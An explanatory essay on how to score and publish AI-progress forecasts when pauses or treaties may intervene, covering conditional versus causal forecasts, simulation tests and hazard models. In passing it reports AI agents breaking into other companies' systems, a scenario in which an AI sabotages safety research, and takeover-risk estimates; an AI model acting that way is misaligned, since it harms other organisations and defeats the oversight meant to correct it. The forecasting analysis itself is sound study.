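"This question is void if, before the milestone arrives and before the end of 2028, the US government orders a stop to all training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google voluntarily stop all such runs, for a total of 90 days or more in any twelve months. A named panel will decide by 31 March 2029 whether this happened, using public statements and any records the companies provide."

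It matters who intervenes, because a pause at one company hardly affects a forecast about the best model from any company. The intervention also has to apply to the quantity being forecast. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra would be irrelevant to a question about models inside companies, but it could affect one about public models. The example covers only training, so it suits questions about models inside companies.

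The 90-day threshold is a compromise. With a doubling time of four months, a 90-day halt sets the trend back by at most 0.74 doublings, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If the halts are shorter, the question is still scored, and the forecaster accepts a small disadvantage. The example counts total days because a 20-day pause every two months would add up to 120 days a year, though no single pause would last 90.

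The judge needs access to more than announcements, since OpenAI disclosed the end of its September pause three weeks late.

If a halt begins in January 2027, a question about a date can still be scored for the time before the halt. In the earlier example, Carla would keep an interim log score of −0.05 and Dev would keep −0.22. But if governments act because the milestone looks near, the halt removes the evidence that would have favored Dev, who expected the milestone sooner.

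### Which worlds get scored

Even a perfectly worded condition leaves this selection problem. Suppose AI progress could turn out to be fast or slow, with equal probability, and that fast progress makes intervention more likely. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the milestone if nobody intervenes | 0.9 | 0.2 |
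| Probability of intervention | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Nobody intervenes in 40% of fast worlds and 90% of slow ones. The probability of no intervention is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and the milestone rate in those worlds is

(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.65 = 0.27 / 0.65 = 0.42

If nobody had been able to intervene, the rate would have been

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The first number is a conditional forecast, the probability of the milestone in worlds where nobody happens to intervene. Of those worlds, 69% are slow. The second is a causal forecast, the probability of the milestone if something outside the system ruled out intervention. Statisticians write them as P(Y | no I) and P(Y | do(no I)), where Y is the milestone, I is intervention and "do" means someone sets the condition from outside.

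"What happens if nobody intervenes" can refer to either the causal or the conditional probability. A forecaster who extends a trend without asking how likely intervention is in fast and slow worlds will usually arrive at something close to the causal probability. But under the void rule, she is scored only in worlds without intervention, where the right answer is 0.42. Her expected Brier score is 0.261 if she says 0.55 and 0.243 if she says 0.42. Over many such questions, her sound causal forecasts would look too high, and a critic might conclude that she overestimates AI progress, when in fact government intervention had removed most of the fast worlds from the sample.

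The gap between conditional and causal forecasts can be much larger. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that the model gave about 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing frontier training, and about 8% if it didn't. The model gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would act that fast only after some great shock, which would also make heavy damages likely. It didn't expect the pause itself to cause disasters. Both numbers could be good conditional forecasts, but they would badly mislead a lawmaker who read them as the effects of her vote.

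FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by telling its AI to imagine advising someone who is about to make the decision. It says this works when one person is deciding, that person supplies the background, and the decision will be made soon and is hard to reverse. A pause law fails at least two of these conditions, because Congress has 535 voting members and could repeal the law later. The company judges the method by how sensible the AI's reasoning looks and reports no test of whether the causal answers are accurate.

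The Forecasting Research Institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts. In the fast-and-slow example, a forecaster could give a probability for each world, 0.9 and 0.2, and weight them by how common the worlds were before anyone decided whether to intervene, which again gives 0.55. For real forecasts, "fast" could mean that the record time horizon had passed a certain level by a date before the decision. The method works only if this split accounts for everything that affects both the decision and the milestone. A security scare that led to a treaty and also slowed companies would still distort the result.

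Weighting the outcomes has the same effect. A scored fast world counts 1/0.4, or 2.5 times, because only 40% of fast worlds have no intervention, and a scored slow world counts 1/0.9, or about 1.1 times. The weights are easy to find if the decision-maker chooses at random with known probabilities. The literature on decision markets, in which an organization bases a decision on traders' conditional forecasts, recommends choosing this way. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the action that looks best can give traders a reason to misreport under any scoring rule, whereas a random choice gives every action some chance of being tested. No government will decide on an AI treaty at random, though, so forecasters would have to estimate the weights, and they would have only one history to apply them to.

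If an intervention is certain, weighting can't help. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a conditional forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for every condition that could occur and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for the conditions that couldn't occur. An ordinary proper scoring rule uses only the part of the forecast for the condition that occurred. Once a permanent ban is certain, a forecaster can therefore predict anything about a world without one without changing her score.

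The Effective Altruism Forum post *forecasting the way i think about it* argues that estimating a policy's effect with all else held equal is hardly forecasting, because a world where only the policy differs can never come about. That is true of real history, but in a computer game researchers can load a saved file, change one thing and continue from there.

### Tests in a world that can be replayed

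In *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock (2021) proposed using simulations that replay history to improve forecasts of what a policy would do. The Forecasting Research Institute has built a small version of this for testing AI systems. In an earlier test, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten, which reports that test without giving numbers, says the systems didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was.

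*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on Civilization, in which computer-run civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The researchers paused each game at turn 60 and gave the forecasters a written report on it. The forecasters then answered questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization's treasury would exceed a certain amount. For causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing and scored the forecasts against how the changed copy played out.

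One pilot switched a civilization's government to a republic, and another added 500 gold to its treasury. Each of nine models made forecasts with and without information about the change. The information brought all nine models' forecasts closer to the outcome in both pilots, with average gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the wording of a condition alone confused a model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.165 when the condition changed nothing and 0.169 when the question had no condition. With the real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The gains may still be consistent with this score if the switch made the games much harder to predict, because a model could then improve on its own uninformed forecast and still do badly.

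The pilots show that researchers can score causal forecasts, but not yet whether AI systems can tell a causal question from a conditional one. Testing this would require questions about republics that arose naturally in many games, as well as republics that the researchers imposed. Lee and colleagues describe that comparison but haven't released it. They also warn that Freeciv's rules are fixed and its players follow simple programs, so skill in the game may not carry over to a world where people adapt to each other.

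A companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), found a weakness that matters more for AI trends. It compared models' accuracy under CRPS with their ECI scores. More capable models did better on Freeciv forecasts 30 turns ahead (correlation +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (correlation −0.42, interval −0.72 to −0.02).

To find out why, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced transmission. The AI systems received 60 steps of the growth as unlabeled numbers and forecast what came next. More capable models again did worse (−0.62), but they did better (+0.61) on series that grew linearly before a similar drop. They had detected the exponential growth and raised their 90th percentiles along with it, which made their scores much worse when the growth stopped.

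The problem did not show up on yes-or-no questions, where the more capable models had better Brier scores in Freeciv (+0.45). Forecasts of 100 and 100,000 cases can get the same score on whether there will be more than 50, whereas CRPS also penalizes a forecast's distance from the actual number.

AI capability has also grown exponentially, and a deliberate intervention could stop it. If the weakness carries over to AI capability, an AI system asked for an unconditional forecast may return something close to a no-intervention forecast. Telling the models what the numbers measured reversed the effect for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's inflation in the 1980s might stabilize after a currency reform, but it still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

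### Scoring the intervention as well

A forecaster can avoid void questions by also stating how likely an intervention is. If she gives a probability for each possibility and a probability of the milestone under each, her joint log score is

ln P(I) + ln P(Y | I)

where I now stands for whichever happened, intervention or none, and Y for whether the milestone arrived. The sum is simply her log score for the combined outcome, so it is proper. The table scores a forecaster who gives intervention a 20% chance and the milestone 60% without it and 20% with it.

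| What happens | Her probability | ln P(I) | ln P(Y given I) | Joint log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention, milestone | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| No intervention, no milestone | 0.32 | −0.22 | −0.92 | −1.14 |
| Intervention, milestone | 0.04 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −3.22 |
| Intervention, no milestone | 0.16 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.83 |

If someone intervenes and the milestone isn't reached, her 60% forecast gets no score under the void rule. Under the joint score she gets −1.83, mostly because she considered intervention unlikely. A rival who gave the same milestone probabilities but only a 2% chance of intervention would get −4.14. Neither can use the intervention as an excuse, because both assigned it a probability in advance.

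The two terms also show where a forecaster went wrong. Someone with poor first terms and good second terms misjudges politics but understands how politics affects AI. If many questions depend on the same treaty, the first term should count only once. Otherwise, a forecaster who gave the treaty a 20% chance would lose 1.61 on each of twenty questions, or 32 in all, for one misjudgment.

The joint score tests only the branch that happened, so if someone intervenes, her 60% goes unscored, as it would under the void rule. The joint score also rewards conditional forecasts, so in the fast-and-slow example her best answers are 35% for intervention and 42% for the milestone if no one intervenes. Someone still has to judge whether an intervention took place, which requires the same careful wording as before. The wording can, for example, distinguish between no halt, a halt of less than 90 days and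 a longer one, so that a brief pause doesn't count the same as a ban.

### How climate and epidemic researchers divide the error

Climate scientists have long published forecasts that depend on what people decide to do. A warming projection combines a climate model with a guess about future emissions, and an error in either can make the projection wrong.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each with the warming observed from its publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came earlier. Ten were consistent with observations. The paper then repeated the comparison using warming divided by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square meter. This shows whether a model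 responded correctly to the forcing it assumed, even if the actual forcing was different. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

The 1988 climate projections by James Hansen and colleagues show how much the adjustment can matter. Their middle scenario, B, predicted about 54% too much warming, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty. Much of the extra forcing came from methane and halocarbons. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out some halocarbons to protect the ozone layer, so part of the error probably came from a deliberate intervention.

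| Projection | Assumed forcing | Skill on warming | Skill after adjusting for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | Grew 97% too fast | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | Grew 27% too fast | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | Flat after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | Grew 55% too fast | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mitchell 1970 | Low, carbon dioxide only | 0.91 | 0.41 |

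The adjustment left the average skill of the 17 projections at 0.69, so it doesn't favor forecasters in general. It removed undeserved penalties from some projections and undeserved credit from others. Mitchell's projection had looked nearly perfect because two errors canceled. It left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the time the oceans take to warm, which made the response too strong.

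The adjustment failed on Scenario C, the scenario with a large intervention, which assumed drastic cuts in emissions. Dividing warming by forcing works when forcing rises steadily, but the oceans keep warming for years after forcing stops rising, so the ratio no longer measures the model's quality.

Epidemic researchers had to deal with faster changes. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In nearly every round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about a factor such as vaccination with two about another, such as a new variant. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) wanted to separate errors in the scenarios from errors in the models.

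They did it by choosing which weeks and scenarios to score. When a variant that a round hadn't anticipated reached half of US infections, they dropped the rest of that round. That happened in seven of the 14 rounds, and such variants emerged after 22 weeks on average. For the weeks they kept, they scored only the one or two scenarios closest to what happened. This left 292 weeks, 173 of them with two scenarios. In total, they scored 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

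In the weeks when the assumptions held, the teams' combined projection had 39% less error than a forecast of no change for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths. It was still overconfident, since its 95% intervals contained the outcome only 78% to 80% of the time. A typical single team's intervals contained it just over 40% of the time. Because the weeks with invalid assumptions were excluded, the remaining overconfidence comes mostly from the models themselves.

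Howerton and colleagues also tested their selection of scenarios. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the best projections. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some projections were right for the wrong reasons. The researchers also lacked the data to check some of the scenarios' assumptions, including those about deliberate interventions such as distancing rules.

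### Rerunning an AI forecast with actual compute

Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with the conditions that actually occurred might be a better test than choosing which weeks to score. For AI, the obvious condition to replace is compute. A forecaster would publish a model that predicts capability from compute and fix everything else in advance. After an intervention, someone else would enter the actual compute and score the result alongside the original forecast.

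Ho and colleagues' estimates are enough for a simple version of this rerun. On the public ECI, their trend predicts about 13 points of growth a year, or about 7 if training compute stays constant. Suppose a treaty freezes compute for a year and the index rises by 8 points. The original forecast was 5 points too high, but the forecast rerun with compute held constant is only 1 point too low, so nearly all of the error came from not foreseeing the treaty. However, their range for growth without extra compute runs from about 2 points to 12. That covers everything from near-standstill to almost normal growth, so the rerun hardly tests the model.

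Compute also predicts capability less well than forcing predicts temperature. Pimpale and colleagues' error roughly doubled when they predicted benchmark scores from training compute instead of release dates. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecast rerun with the actual figure would have predicted that GPT-5 would be weaker. A better rerun would also include compute for experiments and post-training, but companies rarely disclose those figures.

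AI progress also affects compute, because better models attract the money that pays for more chips. Warming, by contrast, has little immediate effect on how much people emit. If a forecaster expects modest progress and a boom follows, actual compute will be high partly because progress was fast. Entering that compute in her model corrects some of her own error and makes her forecast look more accurate than it was.

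The rerun also covers only interventions that work through compute, so it leaves out limits on internal use and bans on releases. The relation between compute and capability that the forecaster fixed in advance might stop holding under a long compute cap, much as the climate adjustment failed on Scenario C.

The method is most useful for an intervention large enough to matter but too short for companies to change how they work, perhaps a halt of a few months. Even then, the rerun requires knowing how much compute was used. There appear to be no published compute estimates for any of 2026's closed frontier models, so only the companies could have done the rerun for that year.

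## Should forecasters model intervention explicitly?

Forecasters can avoid many of these scoring problems by saying beforehand how they treat intervention. Some assume that nobody will intervene, some include the chance of intervention in a single number, and others describe separate paths with and without it.

### Assuming that nobody intervenes

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody slows development, but the group settled on this only in August 2026. It acknowledged then that it had been unclear about whether its dates were for what would really happen. Its supplementary materials implied that it had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice its forecasters hadn't thought much about them, and some had assumed no slowdown. They decided that their forecasts would from then on assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative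 than trying to estimate the chances of various levels of slowdown.

Two prominent forecasts from November 2026 have similar conditions. Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow", according to Mowshowitz's account of Christiano's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

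The best argument for leaving deliberate intervention out of a forecast is that a government deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. An unconditional forecast includes a guess about the government's own decision, so it might be low only because the forecaster expects officials to act. Leaving intervention out also lets people who study compute and algorithms stay within their expertise.

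But to choose well, the government also needs to know what happens if it does act. Most people can't influence that decision, so a student choosing a five-year degree, or a small country planning its schools, needs to know what will probably happen, including anything Washington and Beijing may do about AI.

A more practical problem is that readers miss the condition. The title of the November post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", doesn't mention it. Neither does Kokotajlo's announcement, which Mowshowitz reprints next to the post's careful wording. The authors had therefore dropped the condition themselves before Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted the announcement.

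Lifland described earlier misreadings in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Some readers fixed on the exact year in the scenario's name, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. Journalists attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo even though Lifland's name was right next to the graphs. If readers miss a name beside a graph, they will probably miss a condition in a supplement. Patel presented Christiano's forecast better by putting "absent any slowing down" in the same sentence as the one-in-three chance, so anyone quoting him would have to cut the condition deliberately.

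Christiano's statements about risk show how much a condition can matter. In his Hinton Lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower because they wouldn't build it in the very fastest way. He still called the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses, but gave no number for that case. He came closer to giving numbers for both cases in the Patel interview, where he said the risk over the next year of losing control was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

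### One number for what will happen

Many Metaculus questions ask when something will happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. To answer well, forecasters have to allow for pauses, treaties and canceled releases. The advantage is that anyone can score the answers against events, without a judge to decide whether an intervention was substantial. Readers can also correctly take a forecast date as a prediction of when the event will happen.

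The weakness is that one number combines a belief about technology with a belief about politics. Suppose two forecasters both give a milestone a 35% chance by the end of 2028. The first would say 50% if nobody intervened, but sees a 30% chance that intervention will cause a long delay. The second doesn't expect any intervention and thinks the technology will take longer. If the American and Chinese governments credibly ruled out a slowdown, the first forecaster should move to 50% and the second should stay at 35%. Someone who has seen only the 35% can't tell whether to update it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post asked for a group that regularly updates forecasts of AI governance alongside the technical ones, which would help.

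Such a group would have a hard job. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop whose central forecast was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. Leaving politics out because the interval is so wide doesn't remove the uncertainty, and for readers who take the date as a prediction, it amounts to setting the chance of intervention at zero.

### Separate paths

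In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind an open letter asking for a six-month pause, held a two-day workshop on branching forecasts. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how much countries and laboratories cooperated. Forecasters and subject experts then looked for developments that would make each scenario more likely, and for policies that might affect those developments.

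One question was whether more than ten organizations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, meaning that their largest training runs used at least a tenth of the compute used to train the first transformative AI. In a comparison of hardware policies, the median probabilities were 51% and 68%. Policy-makers want estimates like these, but only about 20 people took part, and on average five or six answered each question, so one person changing her mind could have moved a median by several points. Metaculus itself warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

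The group working on a scenario with a lasting pause also wrote a detailed story. OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 terrorists use a model of that level to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty against training runs above roughly 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the story's date was nearly right. But the incidents that led OpenAI to pause in 2026 involved its own agents, and no treaty followed. In the story China is at least five years behind, whereas the AI Futures Project put the real gap at about four months in August 2026. The treaty's limit is 20 times Grok 4's estimated compute. At the recent growth rate of 5x a year, the largest runs wouldn't reach it until about mid-2027, so a treaty signed in 2026 wouldn't have restricted any training runs at first.

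Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If five independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 33% chance that all of them are. *AI 2027* has this problem. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors had to pick one specific goal for their fictional AI, though they gave it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

*AI 2027* also has two endings. Near the end of the story, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to keep racing or slow down, after signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. The authors considered the race ending more likely. They added the slowdown partly to show what success might look like, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem too confident. They tried to write a slowdown longer than two or three months but couldn't make the geopolitics believable. Readers can infer something from that failed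 attempt about how likely the authors thought a long intervention was, even without a number.

Their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, starts from a similar point and follows a very large intervention. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, calls it a wish list, not another prediction, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. The United States and China take joint control of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centers that both sides can audit. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

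The paper estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Nobody has carried out such a search, so the figure is less certain than its decimal point suggests. The plan depends on the untraced share being small, because a cheating government could use those chips to develop dangerous AI in secret. With 1.5% of chips, the paper calculates, this would take more than a decade. If inspectors traced only 95%, the hidden share would be more than three times as large. On the crude assumption that the time needed fell in proportion, ten years would become three, and the plan's schedule would fail. Still, stating the figure lets critics find this weak point, which a vague promise of "strong verification" would have hidden.

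*Plan A* describes the path with an intervention and the project's date forecasts describe the path without one, but an unconditional forecast also needs the probability of each. The two AI forecasters Alexander consulted put the chance of such a treaty at 1% and 2.2%. At 2.2%, a milestone with a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a treaty would still have about a 49% chance. On those figures, *Plan A* matters as a proposal but would hardly change the forecasts. Smaller interventions matter more to forecasts because they are more likely.

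Researchers can also build the branch into a model. In August the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading model's training run explicitly, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce compute. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a paper, co-written by a METR researcher, on how far slower growth in compute would slow growth in capability. With such a model, anyone can enter the compute cut they expect without first inventing a chain of events. But like a forecast rerun with actual compute, it covers only interventions that work through compute. The AI Futures Project's version also assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI points, which may not hold under a long cap.

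### What a 30% chance of delay does to a date

Once a forecaster has a chance of intervention, combining it with her no-intervention forecast takes one line. If F(t) is her no-intervention probability that the milestone arrives by time t, p is the chance of an intervention and L is the delay it causes, her unconditional probability is

(1 − p) · F(t) + p · F(t − L)

The second term uses an earlier date because a two-year delay puts the world at the end of 2029 where it would otherwise have been at the end of 2027. Suppose she gives the milestone no chance before 2027 and a 30% chance of a two-year delay that starts at once. (All the figures are invented.)

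| Milestone reached by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody intervenes | 25% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| With a two-year delay | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Combined | 18% | 35% | 53% | 68% |

The combined figure for 2028 is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35, and for 2029 it is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.53. If arrivals are spread evenly within each year, her median moves from the end of 2028 to October 2029.

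That is ten months, although the average delay is only about seven (0.3 × 24). The combined forecast reaches only 35% by the end of 2028 and gains only 18 points in all of 2029. A median moves further when the forecast puts little probability just after it.

Ten months is also longer than the shift in Lifland's median date for full coding automation between April and August 2026. If any of the project's authors had been allowing for a delay like this one and stopped in August, the change of definition alone could have produced a revision as large as Lifland's. Nobody outside the project can tell whether that happened, so its dates from before August are harder to compare with later ones.

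Other chances and delays give these results:

| Chance of intervention | Delay | Probability by end of 2028 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Two years | 45% | April 2029 |
| 30% | One year | 43% | May 2029 |
| 30% | Two years | 35% | October 2029 |
| 50% | Two years | 25% | April 2030 |
| 30% | Until after 2030 | 35% | August 2030 |

The formula also shows how far a poor political forecast can move the median. As the chance of a two-year delay rises from 11% to 61%, the workshop's interval, the median moves from May 2029 to June 2030, or about 14 months. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for full coding automation were 26 months apart, and both left intervention out. So the difficulty of forecasting politics is a weak reason to exclude it when the technical part is at least as uncertain. It is a stronger reason when the possible halt is very long. With a 61% chance of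 a permanent halt, the combined probability could never reach one half, so there would be no median date.

### Why the chance should rise with capability

A flat 30% doesn't say when the intervention would come or what would prompt it. Statisticians describe this with a hazard rate, h, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The chance that nobody has intervened by time t is

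exp(−∫ h(s) ds), with the integral running from now to t

A constant rate of 0.18 a year gives a 30% chance of intervention over two years.

Scenarios tend to leave out events that are unlikely in any given month but become likely over time. Lifland gave the example on AXRP of a very unusual event with a 3% chance each month. An author who always writes down the likeliest next step will leave it out every month, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. A scenario could omit an intervention for the same reason.

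More capable models give people more reasons to intervene. OpenAI stopped training in July 2026 after its agents broke into other companies' systems, something earlier models could hardly have done. After that year's hacking incidents, Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By contrast, the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause collected more than 25,000 signatures within five weeks, but the pause did not happen.

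Some companies have also tied their precautions to capability in advance. For example, Anthropic plans to add security when AI doubles its pace of progress, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Such precautions needn't slow research much, though OpenAI's new security measures did.

The simplest hazard that rises with capability doubles each time the index gains a fixed number of points:

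h = h0 · 2^((C − C0)/k)

where C is the best model's ECI score, C0 is today's score, h0 is today's hazard and k is the number of points per doubling. Suppose h0 is 0.05 a year, k is 10 points and the milestone is 40 points away. The table compares growth of 14 points a year, the recent rate, with growth twice as fast.

| | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard after one year | 0.13 a year | 0.35 a year |
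| Chance of intervention within one year | 8% | 14% |
| Time to the milestone without intervention | 34 months | 17 months |
| Chance of intervention before the milestone | 54% | 32% |

If governments and companies react only to how capable the models are, faster progress makes them more likely to intervene within the next year but less likely to intervene before the milestone. They are more alarmed at any given date, but they have half as long to act at each level of capability. The earlier example of fast and slow worlds assumed that fast progress makes intervention more likely overall, which is true if people react strongly to the speed itself.

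This affects the combined forecast substantially. Suppose intervention still has a 30% chance on average, but 50% in cases where the milestone would otherwise arrive by the end of 2028 and 10% in the rest. The probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 then falls from 35% to 25%. If the 50% and 10% are swapped, it rises to 45%. A forecaster who multiplies every probability by the same 70% is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the speed of progress doesn't affect the chance of intervention.

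The hazard of intervention may also stay low for a while and then jump. *AI 2027* describes major government intervention as unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. If that is right, forecasts of the Automated Coder need little adjustment for government action, while forecasts of superintelligence need a lot. OpenAI's pauses don't refute this, because they were short and the company chose them itself.

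The hazard of deliberate intervention may also not keep rising, because more capable models earn more money and look more valuable to a government that fears its rivals. Both Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with Amodei's call. Theft could also remove the option of stopping. Mowshowitz, summarizing Christiano's interview, warns that if a laboratory paused over a dangerous model and the model was then stolen, the laboratory would be in a neck-and-neck race with someone less careful. In his post on timelines, he also distinguishes the arrival of powerful AI from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The hazard of deliberate intervention is effectively zero after that point.

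The data are far too sparse to fit any of these curves. If pauses come at random at a steady rate, OpenAI's two in 2026 are consistent with anything from 0.24 to 7.2 a year (95% interval). No government or group of leading laboratories has halted frontier training for 90 days in the four years since ChatGPT came out, but that record alone doesn't rule out a rate of 0.75 a year. Forecasters would have to choose h0 and k almost entirely by judgment. The formula is still useful because a forecaster who uses it has to state whether she expects people to respond to the date, the level of capability or the speed of progress.

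### Publishing the whole forecast

The fullest version of a forecast has three parts: the no-intervention distribution, the chance of interventions of different sizes, and the combined result. Using the same no-intervention probabilities as before, a forecaster might publish this:

| Intervention | Chance | Milestone by end of 2028 | Milestone by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a halt of less than 90 days | 65% | 50% | 65% |
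| Six-month delay | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Two-year delay | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Halt lasting beyond 2030 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined | | 40% | 56% |

Her combined median is August 2029. She gives intervention a higher total chance (35%) than the forecaster who gives a two-year delay a 30% chance, but her median is two months earlier because most of the interventions she expects are short. A statement like "I think there's a one-in-three chance of a pause" therefore means little without the length of the pause.

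A government deciding whether to act can compare the top row with the rows below it, and the student choosing a degree can use the bottom row. If a treaty is signed or ruled out, both can change the chances of intervention and recalculate without waiting for the forecaster's next update. The forecaster should also say whether her chances of intervention depend on how fast AI advances, since changing that assumption alone moved the 2028 figure between 25% and 45% in the earlier example.

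The AI Futures Project already publishes full distributions for its no-intervention dates, so it would only need to add the chances and lengths of delay. If its forecasters don't trust their political judgment, they could leave the chances blank on the model's web page and let visitors enter their own. The headline date would then change with the visitor's assumption, making the no-intervention condition much harder to overlook than it was in November's title.

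## What if the forecast itself provokes the intervention?

Publishing a forecast can change the chance of the event it describes. Officials who read that AI will automate its own research in 2027 may restrict it, making the event less likely and the forecast self-defeating. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling if investors who read it put more money into AI and make the event more likely.

Moore's law is a well-documented example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who in 1996 called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. The industry's technology roadmaps used the law as a baseline, so companies and governments planned around it. This evidence doesn't show how much slower chips would have improved without the forecast.

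Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic AI forecasts to attract money and talent but also to push regulators to act quickly, so the direction of the net effect is unclear. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a global prediction platform, adds that people who think a disaster is certain may stop trying to prevent it.

### Influence on investors, laboratories and officials

There is much more evidence that people have read AI forecasts than that they have acted on them. The Indian Express suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's chart is holding up the global stock market. It also quotes Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani calling METR's time-horizon evaluations "hugely influential". But the article names no investor who bought shares, and no laboratory that changed its budget, because of the chart. Changes in share prices just after METR publishes a result would only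 partly test whether its work influences investors, because they are also reacting to the models themselves.

*AI 2027* had more than a million readers in its first few weeks, according to the podcast page *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project has also run a role-playing exercise based on the scenario more than 30 times, with players including congressional staffers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These people could influence real decisions, but their participation doesn't show that they did.

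The paper's best-known reader is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of The New York Times interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance then told Douthat in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies* that he had read the paper and was worried. Commenters disagreed about whether the scenario had moved him. One thought it had failed, because Vance worried that a pause would help China, while another was encouraged that he hadn't dismissed a pause outright.

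No restriction on AI has followed that anyone can trace to the scenario. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security incidents.

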